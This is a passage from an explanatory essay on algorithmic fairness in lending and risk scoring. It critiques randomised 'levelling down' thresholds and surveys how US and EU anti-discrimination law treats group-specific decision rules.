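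But these arguments give little support to the bank's lottery for group A. Jain and colleagues limit their case to scarce goods, and the bank isn't short of money. Broome's account also requires that people with stronger claims get better chances. If an applicant's claim to a loan depends on the chance of repaying, the flat lottery fails this requirement, because it gives applicants who score 0.76 and those who score 0.26 the same 50% chance of a loan. A lottery in which the chance of a loan rises with the chance of repaying would meet the requirement within group A but not between the groups. Applicants in group A with a 90% chance of repaying would have an 80% chance of a loan, while those in group B with a 57% chance of repaying would be certain to get one.

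Uncertainty about outcomes doesn't justify the lottery either. Weerts and colleagues consider this defence because the two-threshold method holds draws only for people with middling scores, but they reply that scores can be a poor guide to real uncertainty and that nothing limits how far apart the thresholds may be. In the credit data, they are far enough apart that Black applicants who score 84 are still in the draw. The method also randomises the wrong group. The score separates good payers from defaulters better in group A than in group B, so the bank is more certain about group A's applicants, yet they are the ones who face the draw. The size of the lottery depends on the gap between the two ROC curves, not on how unsure the bank is about any applicant.

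Lotteries are easier to defend when they break ties. With a slack of 0.15, the bank had 50 extra loans for the 200 applicants in group B who score 0.40. The score does not distinguish between these people, so a draw treats them as well as any other method could. Jain and colleagues, however, reject lotteries in criminal justice because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts, whatever happens to others. The flat rule that Small and colleagues fitted to COMPAS would give all white men with scores from 24 up to 41 the same 11.6% chance of being labelled high-risk, even though those at the top of this range are almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

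### What the law allows in the United States

A group-specific rule raises a legal problem whether or not it involves a lottery. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. If the groups are races or sexes, a rule that revokes approvals only in group A appears to be disparate treatment of that group.

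The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on those grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has expressly barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Government bodies are also bound by the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and courts applying it rarely accept decisions based on race. Hellman argues that the law permits some uses of race inside an algorithm to make its predictions more accurate, but that would not cover a lottery that makes decisions about one group less accurate.

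Wanting to avoid unequal results is not a reliable legal defence. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal disparate treatment. The city had levelled down, since nobody was promoted on the results. American courts have sometimes allowed levelling down, however. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, because Black and white residents had equally lost the pools. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the case to show that formally equal treatment can still express contempt for one group.

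Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. It also revoked earlier presidential approvals of disparate-impact rules. It didn't change any statute or court precedent, because a president cannot do that by order. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and tenants and home buyers can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. For credit, the consumer-finance regulator's 2026 rule went further by making intent the test for neutral-looking criteria, but that rule is being challenged in court.

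The order therefore removed much of the federal pressure to look for gaps between groups, but it did not newly permit anyone to close them with group-specific thresholds. That pressure had usually concerned approval rates, as in the 80 percent rule, rather than error rates.

### What the law allows in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. It covers employment and publicly available goods and services, such as loans. Separate directives cover sex. Direct race discrimination has no general defence of good purpose, so giving members of group A a lower chance of a loan would be hard to justify. Statistical accuracy isn't a defence for treating men and women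 differently either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ended the exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

The ban on indirect discrimination remains fully enforceable. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The bank in the example could therefore have to explain why it refuses 40% of group B's good payers and show whether better data or a different model would do less harm. A European lender thus has a stronger legal reason than an American one to measure the gap and improve its score.

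The directives also permit positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. In *Kalanke* (1995) the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men for jobs where women were underrepresented, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. A threshold that applies automatically to everyone in a group looks more like the rule the court rejected, and a lottery leaves even less room for individual assessment. Levelling down would be harder still to defend as positive action, because it gives the disadvantaged group nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues also find that levelling down fits EU law less well than American law, since EU law is meant to bring real improvements for disadvantaged groups as well as equal treatment.

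The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That solves part of the auditor's problem of not knowing who belongs to which group. But this permission does not extend to using the data to decide people's cases, and the equality directives still apply to those decisions. The directives would probably also apply to methods that estimate group membership instead of using actual membership, since an applicant could still be denied a loan for seeming to belong to group A.
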